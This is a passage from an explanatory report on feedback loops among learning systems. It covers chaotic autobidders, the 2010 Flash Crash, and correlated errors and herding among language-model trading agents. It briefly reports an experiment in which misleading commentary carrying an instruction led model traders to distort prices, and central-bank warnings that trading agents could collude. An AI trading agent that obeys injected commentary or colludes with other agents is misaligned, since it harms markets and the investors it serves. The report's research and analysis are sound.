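| 1.5 | 1 | 4.48 | 0.11 | 1.85 | 2.32 | 1.44 | 3.34 |
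| ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | 1 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 5.18 | 0.03 | 0.73 |

At a step size of 0.9, the gain is −0.8 and the multiplier settles at 2. At ln 3, the gain is −1.2 and the multiplier alternates between 1 and 3. This limit cycle is stable, since two rounds shrink a small deviation from it to about 23% of its size. Above a step size of about 1.26, the cycle lasts four rounds instead of two. As the step size grows further, the cycle length doubles to eight and keeps doubling, after smaller and smaller increases in step size, until chaos begins. At 1.5, the multiplier already varies without repeating. Two runs that start with multipliers of 1.00 and 1.01 stay close for several rounds, but by round 13 their multipliers are 4.8 and 2.7.

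The proof of chaos relies on finding a cycle of exactly three rounds. At a step size of ln 5, a multiplier that starts at 1 is at 0.94 after three rounds, below its starting value. One that starts just below 2 is above its starting value after three rounds, because each round multiplies its small deviation from 2 by about −2.2. The update curve has no jumps, so some starting value between 1 and 2 must recur exactly after three rounds. That cycle goes through roughly 1.02, 4.9 and 0.04.

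In 1975 Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that if a continuous rule for updating a single number has a cycle of three rounds, it also has cycles of every other length. The rule also has an uncountable set of starting points, any two of which lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. This behaviour is called Li–Yorke chaos. For v = 2, the proof by Anagnostides and colleagues covers every step size from ln 5 upwards, although chaos begins at smaller step sizes. They acknowledge that the set of chaotic starting points in the theorem may be so thin that a random start never lands on it.

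These step sizes are also very large. With a step size of ln 5, an autobidder that wins an item worth 2 for a price of 1 then multiplies all its bids by five.

The chaos in the table also depends on the two autobidders starting and remaining identical, although Anagnostides and colleagues construct other markets in which chaos does not need this symmetry. If one multiplier is slightly above 2 and the other slightly below, the lower bidder faces higher prices and cuts its bids further, while the higher bidder faces lower prices and raises its own. Each round multiplies the difference between the multipliers by 1 + ηv, which is above 1 for every step size. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, found the same instability when bids adjust continuously. The slightest asymmetry sent the two bidders to an equilibrium with one multiplier at 2 and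 the other at 1.

### What the swings cost

In the simulations of this market, chaos left average welfare (the total value that the bidders win) and average revenue at 4, the same as at the fixed point. Welfare stays at 4 because each bidder always wins its favourite item. Revenue averages 4 because of how the update rule works. Taking logarithms and adding up T rounds gives

ln m(T) − ln m(0) = η × (sum of 2 − m(t) over the T rounds).

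If the multiplier stays between two positive limits, the left side stays bounded. Dividing by T shows that the average multiplier must approach 2. The cycle between 1 and 3 has this average, and so does the three-round cycle.

In this kind of auction, a multiplier below 1 is never better than a multiplier of 1, so a designer might sensibly give an autobidder a floor of 1. Anagnostides and colleagues report that this floor removes the chaos in this example and leaves a two-round cycle. At a step size of ln 5, the multiplier alternates between 1 and 5. Its average is 3, so the advertisers now pay 3 on average for an item worth 2. The floor makes the bids predictable, but it also breaks the target because it cuts off the very low bids that had compensated for the high ones.

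Average performance fell in another example, which had a single autobidder and many small items with different minimum prices. With a multiplier of m, the bidder wins items worth m and pays m²/2. It updates its multiplier by adding η times the slack. This update is a rescaled version of the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos. At the fixed point, m = 2, welfare and revenue are both 2. In simulations of the chaotic regime, both averaged well below 2.

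The loss comes from the variance of the multiplier. Average slack is still zero, so the average of m equals the average of m²/2. The average multiplier is therefore 1 + √(1 − variance), which falls as the variance grows. At η = 3, where the logistic map is fully chaotic, average welfare and revenue are 4/3, a third lower than at the fixed point. The bidder meets its target on average but wins fewer items. This example also shows that an autobidder can become chaotic without a learning rival.

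### Cycles and chaos without large steps

Reducing the step size would eliminate the chaos in both examples. Paes Leme and colleagues studied the limit of ever smaller and more frequent steps, where bids adjust continuously and each multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack. They proved that two bidders always converge to some equilibrium under mild conditions.

Bids can cycle when each of three bidders sets the price another pays. In one example, bidder 1 sets the price for bidder 2, bidder 2 sets the price for bidder 3, and bidder 3 sets the price for bidder 1. If bidder 1 raises its bids, bidder 2 pays more and lowers its own. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its bids, which makes bidder 1 pay more and cut back. The original increase leads to a decrease only after its effects pass through the other two bidders, and the bids oscillate.

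Each link in a ring of bidders reverses the direction of a change, so the ring's behaviour depends on whether the number of links is odd or even. In simulated rings of four, an increase came back around the ring as an increase, and the bidders locked into alternating high and low multipliers. Rings of five oscillated. Nine bidders in three linked rings of three produced quasiperiodic motion, which combines rhythms whose periods have an irrational ratio. This motion never repeats exactly, but it remains fairly predictable because small errors don't grow exponentially as they do in chaos.

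Convergence also depended on the auction format. If winners pay their own bids, all multipliers converge to 1 whatever the market's structure. In one simulated market with six bidders, the multipliers converged when the price was a weighted average of the winner's bid and the second-highest bid, with less than about 85% of the weight on the second-highest bid. However, bidding the same multiple of every item's value may not be the best strategy when winners pay their own bids, so autobidders might not keep using it.

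Autobidders that adjust continuously can behave chaotically, not only quasiperiodically. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that they can imitate a broad class of other systems as closely as one likes, including Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit with chaotic voltages. The main obstacle was that competing bidders mostly reduce one another's slack, whereas parts of the circuit reinforce each other. They solved this by adding bidders whose multipliers track 3 − m, where m is the multiplier of an existing bidder. When m rises, the added bidder's multiplier falls and a third bidder faces less competition, so a rise in m can now increase the third bidder's slack. Many small items with suitable minimum prices reproduce the circuit's non-linear part.

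In the simulated market, tiny differences grew about tenfold every 16 units of the model's time. All the multipliers in the construction stay above 1, so a floor would not remove this chaos. The imitation result is proved, but the evidence that the resulting market is chaotic is partly numerical. Producing the chaos also takes a carefully designed set of bidders and items, so the example rules out a general guarantee of convergence but does not suggest that ordinary ad markets behave this way.

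### Chaos in simple games

Researchers had seen such behaviour in learning agents long before autobidding. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) models two agents that play rock-paper-scissors and choose moves more often if they have worked well. The agents act many times between updates, so large steps do not cause the behaviour. If the agents forget nothing and ties score zero, their strategies move quasiperiodically. An earlier paper by Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer showed that chaos can occur if a tie rewards one player at the other's expense.

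Sato and Crutchfield then gave the agents slight memory loss. When a tie was worth 0.5 to one player, the players' behavior settled into a limit cycle if a tie was worth 0.025 to the other, and became chaotic if it was worth −0.365. Faster forgetting can make such systems more stable. In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, the behavior of rock-paper-scissors players typically became chaotic through period doubling as one player's memory loss decreased. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) shows that memory loss can prevent chaos among identical agents who choose between two options.

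Another possible remedy is to let agents adjust their own step sizes. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea on drivers who choose between two roads that slow down as they fill up. The share of drivers on the first road follows the same equation as the forecasters' weight p, with α proportional to the step size and the amount of traffic. The drivers take larger steps when the two roads have performed about equally well, and smaller steps when one road has been clearly better.

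Li–Yorke chaos provably persists if the smallest permitted step is large enough, except when the equilibrium is an exact 50–50 split. The proof also shows why adapting the step size does not prevent the chaos. The rule responds to the two roads' average performance, which evens out while traffic still swings wildly, so the step size approaches a constant. The theorem does not cover rules whose steps shrink towards zero.

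Some of the chaos may be temporary or avoidable, because the chaotic states can coexist with a regular cycle that attracts many starting points. Adapting the step can make the outcome worse. In one simulation that started with 20% of drivers on the first road, the adaptive rule led to chaos, while a fixed step equal to the size the adaptive step eventually reached led to a regular cycle.

### Exploration as a stabiliser

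Agents that explore respond less sharply to changes in payoffs. In Q-learning, a common method, an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(estimate/T), where T is the exploration rate. With two actions, a one-unit change in the difference between the estimates changes the choice probability by at most 1/(4T), so doubling T halves that maximum.

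In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) calculated how much exploration agents need in randomly generated games. The agents needed little when one agent's gain was exactly another's loss, and more as their payoffs became less closely opposed. The amount also rose with the number of agents each one interacted with directly, but not with the total number of agents. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors with 50 agents, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough when each agent played its two neighbours in a ring. When every agent played all the others, they needed a far higher rate.

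The theory is exact only for a very large number of actions, but simulations with 50 actions showed the same pattern. The result is less encouraging for systems that all respond to one shared signal, such as trading programs that follow the same price, because these systems resemble the fully connected group more than the ring.

Exploration also reduces an agent's reward for as long as it continues. If one of two actions is better by one unit, an agent still picks the worse one 3% of the time at temperature T = 0.3, 27% at T = 1 and 42% at T = 3. The agents therefore settle at a different point from the equilibrium they would reach if each always chose its best action.

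### Why good averages do not imply convergence

Algorithms can cycle endlessly and still meet the no-regret guarantee described earlier, which compares an algorithm's average result with that of the best fixed choice. If your opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played each move a third of the time, any fixed move would have averaged zero against that record. If you have also averaged zero, you have no regret, even if both of you changed strategy constantly.

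*Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that a standard no-regret learning rule, in continuous time, can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system if the game has suitable payoffs. One of its examples reproduces the chaotic Lorenz system, the source of the phrase "butterfly effect", while average regret falls towards zero in proportion to 1/T, where T is the elapsed time. The no-regret guarantee limits only cumulative regret, so steady, cyclic and chaotic play can all satisfy it.

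A similar argument applies to autobidders that adjust continuously. Each multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack, so the total slack equals the multiplier's net change. If the multiplier stays bounded, the average slack approaches zero, and the advertiser meets its target over a long campaign even if the bids never settle.

Matching the equilibrium on average is a weaker property than having no regret. Suppose a road takes 60 minutes when all drivers use it and proportionally less when fewer do. If drivers split evenly between two such roads, everyone travels for 30 minutes. If they instead adjust in such large steps that the first road's share alternates daily between 20% and 80%, that share still averages 50%. But each day, 80% of drivers spend 48 minutes on the crowded road and 20% spend 12 minutes on the other, an average of 40.8 minutes. A driver who always took the same road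 would average 30 minutes, so the drivers have substantial regret even though their average behaviour is at equilibrium. Guarantees that regret vanishes usually require steps that shrink over time, or continuous adjustment.

Farina and Perdomo extend their results on no-regret algorithms to several firms that retrain in a shared environment, using essentially the same proof. The individual models may keep changing, as with a single firm.

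### Evidence from live markets

The two autobidding papers use theory and simulation rather than auction records. Paes Leme and colleagues, who all worked at Google, note that real advertising systems use controllers that adjust bids in proportion to the slack, including versions that adjust the logarithm of the multiplier, so the update rules are realistic in form. But in the models, each autobidder has perfect information about its values and the same auction repeats forever. In a live auction, demand changes by the hour, so bids would swing even if the feedback loop were stable. Distinguishing swings caused by demand from those caused by feedback would require records of multipliers, targets and traffic for many competing campaigns, which usually only the platform holds.

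A small example from pricing shows how systems that are stable alone can be unstable together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were repricing the same textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, in response to each other. One repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule would have settled after one update. Together they had a loop gain of about 1.27, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million. Both rules were fixed and ignored sales and profits, so the case shows how gains combine in a real market but not how often learning systems become unstable in the same way.

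## Trading agents that act on the same signals

Exchanges record every trade, so researchers can reconstruct a feedback loop in a financial market second by second. The most studied case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered in just over half an hour. The programs involved were much simpler than today's trading agents, but they reacted to signals that they and other programs had helped to produce.

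### The sequence on 6 May 2010

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length the official account, a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to the report, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when the market was already volatile and had few buyers. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to hedge shares it owned. Its selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

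High-frequency traders, whose computers trade rapidly and hold little for long, bought the first contracts sold, along with other buyers. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or index funds, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of that morning's level.

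The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. The price steadied when trading resumed and was nearly back to its earlier level by 3:08. Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below where those securities had traded at 2:40.

### How volume can feed on itself

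A large seller has good reason to sell faster when recent volume is high, because a busy market can usually absorb more. But volume also rises when intermediaries trade the same contracts among themselves, which brings in no new buyers. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) gives an example in which an intermediary buys futures contracts from a fund, keeps a fraction q of them and hedges the rest by selling stocks. If the traders who buy those stocks hedge in the same way by selling futures, each contract the fund sells leads to the sale of another (1 − q)² contracts in the futures market.

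If this repeats within the minute, one contract from the fund ends up producing 1/(1 − (1 − q)²) contracts of volume. The fund's program then sells 9% of that volume in the next minute, so its loop gain is

g = 0.09/(1 − (1 − q)²).

When intermediaries keep 20% at each step, the gain is 0.25, and the program sells a third faster than it would if its own sales did not count. When they keep 5%, the gain is 0.92, and the program eventually sells 13 times as fast. Below about 4.6%, the gain exceeds 1, and sales accelerate every minute even if nobody else's trading increases. Real intermediaries don't pass contracts on in fixed proportions, but the calculation shows how a rule that is harmless on most days can make sales keep accelerating when nobody wants to hold the contracts.

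*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) tests this kind of seller in a simulated market. Whether a crash occurred depended critically on the seller's limit as a share of recent volume and on the time between its orders. These settings correspond to the step size and update frequency in other feedback loops.

### What researchers still dispute

Kirilenko and colleagues had data on every E-mini trade by account for that day and the three days before. High-frequency traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell when it fell. This pattern did not change during the crash, so the crash did not require their programs to malfunction. Slower market makers usually did the opposite, but their pattern did change. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

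The seller's role is more disputed. Waddell & Reed, which placed the order, rejected the blame in a statement quoted by the trade publication FOW in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. It argued that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily, and that the E-mini had risen while the firm was selling. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) recounts a similar objection from Nanex, a market data company, which found that the program never sold immediately to waiting buyers and made most of its sales after the price had hit bottom.

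The official figures partly support Nanex on timing, because 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts remained unsold at 2:45. The program kept selling while the market recovered, so its selling alone can't explain the crash. The evidence on order type conflicts. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half the sell orders waited at a set price and half were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

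Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) offers suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. When this happens, a large seller in one market depends on the buyers in that market alone.

The CFTC later also blamed a London trader, Navinder Sarao, alleging in its complaint that he had directly contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders he never intended to fill, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Sarao pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, but his plea does not establish how much his orders moved the market that afternoon. These explanations are compatible, and a single event gives researchers little evidence for telling them apart.

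### Errors that more agents cannot average away

In the 2010 flash crash, different trading programs began to act alike by responding to prices and volume. Agents built on language models may make similar decisions before anyone trades, because the models were trained on similar data and are given the same news. A market with many agents would average out their independent mistakes, but not the ones they share.

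Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, calculate how much remains. They split each agent's trade into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder, treated here as the agent's error. Suppose that each of N agents has an error of variance σ², and that the average correlation between two agents' errors is c. The variance of the summed errors contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of cσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean error:

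(1 − c)σ²/N + cσ².

Only the first term shrinks as agents join. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so c is about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance of mean error | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| No limit | 0.0100 | 0 |

A million such agents would average out their errors no better than 2.1 independent ones.

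The figures come from seven language models that each responded to 64 trading scenarios, which varied in price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, and correlated the remainder for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation rose with the pair's average capability, whether measured by a knowledge and reasoning test or by people's ratings of chatbots. Pairs from the same company were not significantly more correlated than pairs from different companies. If that holds more widely, buying models from several companies would not remove the floor.

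However, seven models are a small sample. Each one appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and a standard significance test will probably overstate the certainty. The remainder also includes any sensible response to the analysts' opinions or the recent trend, so it is not pure error. More capable models may agree more because they respond to those clues more consistently. The correlation shows that the models would trade alike, which is harmful only when what they agree on is wrong.

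### When a correction overshoots

Even agents that know the right price can destabilise a market by correcting it too hard. In the simulated market that Ross and colleagues built, the price moves by k times the average net order, where k is the price impact. Suppose each agent orders λ units for every dollar between the true value F and the price P. The paper does not take the next step, but its price rule then implies

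P(t+1) − F = (1 − kλ)·(P(t) − F).

The loop gain is therefore 1 − kλ. The price overshoots the true value once kλ exceeds 1 and diverges once it exceeds 2.

Ross and colleagues estimated λ for three models but give no value for k. Three invented values show how the gain would change between a deep market, where orders barely move the price, and a thin one:

| Model | λ | Gain at k = 0.5 | Gain at k = 1 | Gain at k = 1.5 |
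|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 0.43 | −0.15 | −0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 0.38 | −0.25 | −0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 0.25 | −0.51 | −1.27 |

The most aggressive of the three traders corrects mispricing fastest in the deep market, but it is also the only one that makes the price diverge in the thin market. Trades move the price more when buyers withdraw, as they did in 2010, so an agent that steadies a market on most days may destabilise it on its worst days.

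Shared errors make the price vary even before the loop becomes unstable. If v is the variance of the agents' mean error, and the errors are independent from one round to the next, the price keeps a permanent variance of k²v/(1 − g²). For Claude Haiku 4.5, raising k from 1 to 1.5 multiplies this variance by nine. Adding agents does little to reduce it, because v cannot fall below the floor. In practice, agents eventually run out of cash or shares, which limits how far the swings can grow.

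### Language-model traders with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues then had language models trade a single asset over 100 rounds, during which its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The agents could see recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. They traded alongside noise traders, who placed random orders. Each simulation used models from one family, with five runs per condition.

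The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language-model traders grew. When they made up the whole market, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini, the most aggressive model, had the lowest error, as the formula predicts for a market that isn't too thin. The test was easy because the agents were given an estimate of the right answer and only had to act on it.

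In the next experiment, every agent also read market commentary each round. Neutral commentary did little harm. The misleading commentary all said that the estimate was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. Average pricing error now rose with the models' share of the market, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% under neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

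The price rule suggests that much of this error came from a stable loop that settled at the wrong price. Agents who all underestimate the value by 25–30% have the same loop gain as before, but they drive the price towards their estimate and hold it there. Volatility also rose, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

The result comes from only three runs per condition, and in every round all the traders received the same message, which included an instruction. Real news is seldom so uniform. Still, the experiment shows that the same language models can switch from correcting prices to distorting them when their information changes.

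### Selling because prices fall

Agents with accurate information can also make a crash worse if they sell because the price is falling. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three language models traded a position, then filled a simulated market with agents that made the same decisions. In a crash about as large as that of 2010, the price fell by 9.2%, compared with 17.3% when the market included 400 agents that sold when prices fell.

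*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives a formula that helps to interpret that increase. If a fall of 1% triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of g%, and g is below 1, the total fall is 1/(1 − g) times the original, by the same arithmetic as the video clip's fixed point. The gain, g, rises with the agents' share of the market, the proportion of them that follow the selling rule, how much each sells and how far each sale moves the price.

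By this formula, going from 9.2% to 17.3% corresponds to a gain of about 0.47. That is only a rough equivalent, because the cascade must stop once the agents have sold their whole positions.

Wang and Saxena also tested what happens when agents react to a single false headline. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Limit Up-Limit Down, the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks, did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline. Under the real rule, a pause begins only after the best quote has stayed at the limit of a permitted price band for 15 seconds, so a shorter burst of selling can end without triggering one.

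In 2010, by contrast, the futures exchange's software checked whether a chain of waiting orders was about to push the E-mini more than six index points, roughly half a percent, and paused trading before those orders could go through. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction. The price steadied immediately afterwards, so the pause plausibly broke the loop, though one recovery can't prove it.

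Hard limits outside the language model did better in Wang and Saxena's simulations. An automatic freeze on orders and fixed loss limits removed both the headline crash and the amplification of the 2010-sized crash across 15 variations of the simulation. Ordinary code works better here because it can enforce limits without waiting for the model to finish reasoning, and the model cannot make exceptions to them.

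Even a hard limit can add to a crash if all it does is trigger sales. In 2010, falling prices triggered many retail investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops below a chosen level. There were few buyers for these orders, and the prices of some shares fell further.

### Shared models and shared risk rules

In Kohli's simulation of automated wealth management, shared risk rules matter more for a market-wide sell-off than having too many agents run on too few models. The work of Ross and colleagues might suggest that the latter is the main danger. In the simulation, an agent for each client forms views on 20 large American companies and trades their shares. Kohli generated the underlying returns by resampling real ones from 1990 to 2022. Half the agents cut their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve their exposure after a client has lost more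 than 15%. These agents check risk every day and trade immediately.

The main measure is the five-day fall in the whole market that is exceeded just 1% of the time, counting only price changes that the agents cause. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Kohli also simulated an older kind of automated adviser with identical views, which reviewed each client every 21 trading days on staggered dates. The always-on agents caused worst-case falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those caused by the older advisers.

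Model concentration had almost no effect on the worst-case fall. In the baseline, one provider served about 80% of clients. Replacing it with ten equal providers changed the worst-case fall by 0.2%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. An agent that favors one company usually buys its shares with money from selling another's, so shared views move money around the market more than out of it, whereas the risk rules make many agents sell everything at once.

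Kohli can reach such a different conclusion about shared views from Ross and colleagues because, in a market with only one asset, a shared view of that asset is a view of the whole market.

Kohli finds that shared views cause crowding, where many agents buy or sell the same shares together. When the agents acted more strongly on their views, extreme price distortions in single shares grew from 3.90% to 4.85%, while the market-wide measure barely changed. The evidence that more providers would substantially reduce crowding is weak. Ten equal providers reduced Kohli's measure of crowding by only 1% to 5%, probably because Kohli assumes that nearly half the variation in models' views is common to all providers. That figure comes from Ross and colleagues, so the simulation doesn't test it independently. Giving more weight to each client's circumstances reduced crowding by 10% to 15%, but slightly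 increased market-wide selling.

Provider diversity helped most when a single provider made a mistake. An error by the dominant provider caused a peak fall of 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for the same error by one of ten equal providers. When the error reached every provider, as a false news story might, diversity made no difference.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower 2008 crisis, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the low was slightly less deep. The danger is therefore greatest in fast declines, when the agents' selling adds to everyone else's.

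### Keeping agents from selling together

The remedies that worked in Kohli's simulations changed how the agents traded, not which models they used:

| Change | Effect on the worst-case market-wide fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No clear effect |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Capping agents' daily trading after heavy flows | −35% |
| Giving agents different risk settings | −52% |
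| The last three together | −63% |

Different settings help because fewer agents cross their thresholds on the same day, just as a cutoff is less disruptive when scores are spread out. They also reduce the need for emergency measures. The cap restricted trading on 14.6% of days when used alone and 0.7% when combined with the other two changes, with no measurable loss in clients' risk-adjusted returns.

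The best remedy depends on the rule that triggers the selling. When all the agents used volatility targets, giving them different settings reduced the worst-case fall by 65%, while slowing their trades reduced it by 19%. When all of them cut exposure after losses, slowing their trades reduced it by 34%, and giving them different settings had no clear effect. In that case, clients with different portfolios already hit their loss limits at different times, and the main problem was the size of the sudden sales.

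Kohli's estimates depend heavily on the assumed effect of orders on prices. In the main version, the price impact grows with the square root of the accumulated orders, so each extra sale lowers the price less than the one before, which limits cascades. When Kohli made the impact proportional to the orders and gave every agent the risk rules, raising the agents' share from 5% to 20% increased the worst-case fall from 3.1% to 10.5%. The model represents other investors only through this price formula. Real investors might buy the cheap shares and dampen the fall, or sell ahead of the agents and deepen it.

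### Agents that change with their results

The agents in these simulations respond to prices, but their profits don't change how they make later decisions. Many other trading agents do adapt to their results. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies, 80 of which tested complete trading systems in backtests, benchmarks, simulations or live markets. Such systems may learn from past trades in their prompts, update a memory, retrain their weights or rewrite their own strategy code. A backtest cannot measure their loop gain, because it replays recorded prices that do not react to the agent's orders.

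In research published by the European Central Bank in 2026, simulated investors used Q-learning to decide whether to redeem their shares in an investment. Redeeming brought a small, certain return, while staying in paid nothing if there was a default. Each default they experienced lowered their estimate of the value of staying, and they redeemed too much as a result. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. It resembles the lock-in of the video service that stopped showing a clip after one unlucky trial. Because a default affects everyone who stayed in, many agents can lower their estimates at the same time.

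Two theoretical papers consider both adaptation and similarity among agents. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, model agents that extract features from market data and adapt how they trade on them. They study how instability can arise when the agents' features are too similar. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, analyse three effects that reinforce one another: predictions that move the market, algorithms that herd, and people who grow dependent on AI. Agents that learn from one another's effects may also become chaotic, like the forecasters and autobidders described earlier, but a crash can happen without chaos.

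### Central-bank warnings and observed events

The market disruptions on record involved automation simpler than language models. Kohli recalls that in October 1987, investors managed $60–90 billion of shares with portfolio insurance, formulas that sold as prices fell. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar holdings cut their positions together, and the Flash Crash followed in 2010. All three events show that automated or formula-driven selling can coincide on a large scale, but they provide little evidence of how language models would behave.

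Language-model agents have since reached ordinary investors. According to Wang and Saxena, the American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the chair of the SEC 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by such agents.

In April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was running simulations and scenario analyses of AI risks to the financial system. She rejected the committee's view that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs. In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) urged central banks to adapt quickly and cooperate so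 that the next technological surprise would not become a test of financial stability.

The Bank's warnings became more specific during the year but remained conditional. Breeden said that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift, according to Computer Weekly. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its own assessment that month, the committee considered agents at different institutions that respond to similar information or to one another (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

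The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Computer Weekly reports that the three institutions are also considering whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches, which could restrict or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

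## Making a loop settle

A trading halt stops a loop from outside after it has gone wrong. An operator can also change the loop itself so that deviations die out. The right change depends on the size and sign of the gain.

### Measuring the gain with added noise

An operator could look for feedback by switching the predictor off and seeing what changes. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) explains that this is often impractical in large systems, because other software depends on the predictions and nobody may know how that software should behave without them. The paper's example of feedback is a search engine whose classifier has learned that news pages attract many clicks. If the engine displays those pages prominently, they attract more clicks, and the classifier becomes more confident that they are news.

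Their test leaves the predictor on. The operator adds a small random amount to each prediction before using it, then checks whether the next round's predictions follow the added noise. The noise is unrelated to trends or to the quality of the items, so it can affect later predictions only through the loop. If the loop is linear, the gain is the slope of a regression:

g ≈ covariance(next prediction, noise) / variance(noise).

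The standard error of the estimated gain is the standard deviation of the next predictions divided by the product of √n and the standard deviation of the noise, where n is the number of items. If the next predictions for 100,000 clips have a standard deviation of 20 seconds and the noise has one of 1 second, the standard error is about 0.06. Much of tomorrow's prediction can be predicted from today's, and the operator can subtract that part first. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the standard error falls to 0.016, which is small enough to tell a gain of 0.9 from a gain of 1.

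These formulas treat the clips as independent. With separate noise for each item, the test also misses feedback that passes through something all the items share. If a thousand trading programs each added their own noise to their orders, the noise would nearly cancel out in the market price. The regression would show almost no feedback, even if the programs' combined reaction had a gain of 1.2. Detecting that loop would require adding the same noise to every program's orders, and each trading period would then count as only one observation.

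Wager and colleagues also fit curved feedback, including sudden jumps. They tested this on a classifier that a search engine was using and was about to connect to other predictive systems. They added artificial feedback to logged data using about half a dozen rules, then simulated five periods. The estimated curve had roughly the right shape, although the rules broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The pilot shows that the method can find artificial feedback in realistic data, but it doesn't show a gain for the real search engine.

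Hardt's method of estimating the gain from two successive retrainings, described earlier, needs no added noise. Hardt points out that it also lets the operator calculate the fixed point without waiting for the loop to reach it. For the clip whose successive predictions were 20, 9 and 22.2 seconds, the estimated gain is −1.2. The clip's own appeal is therefore 9 + 1.2 × 20 = 33 seconds, and the fixed point is 33/2.2 = 15 seconds.

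The service could deploy 15 immediately and end the oscillation, but the next full retraining would still multiply any small error by −1.2. The estimate is also wrong if the clip's appeal changes between the two retrainings. A five-second rise, for example, would have produced an estimate of −1.65. Added noise avoids this problem because it is unrelated to changes in the clip's appeal.

### Lowering the gain with a penalty

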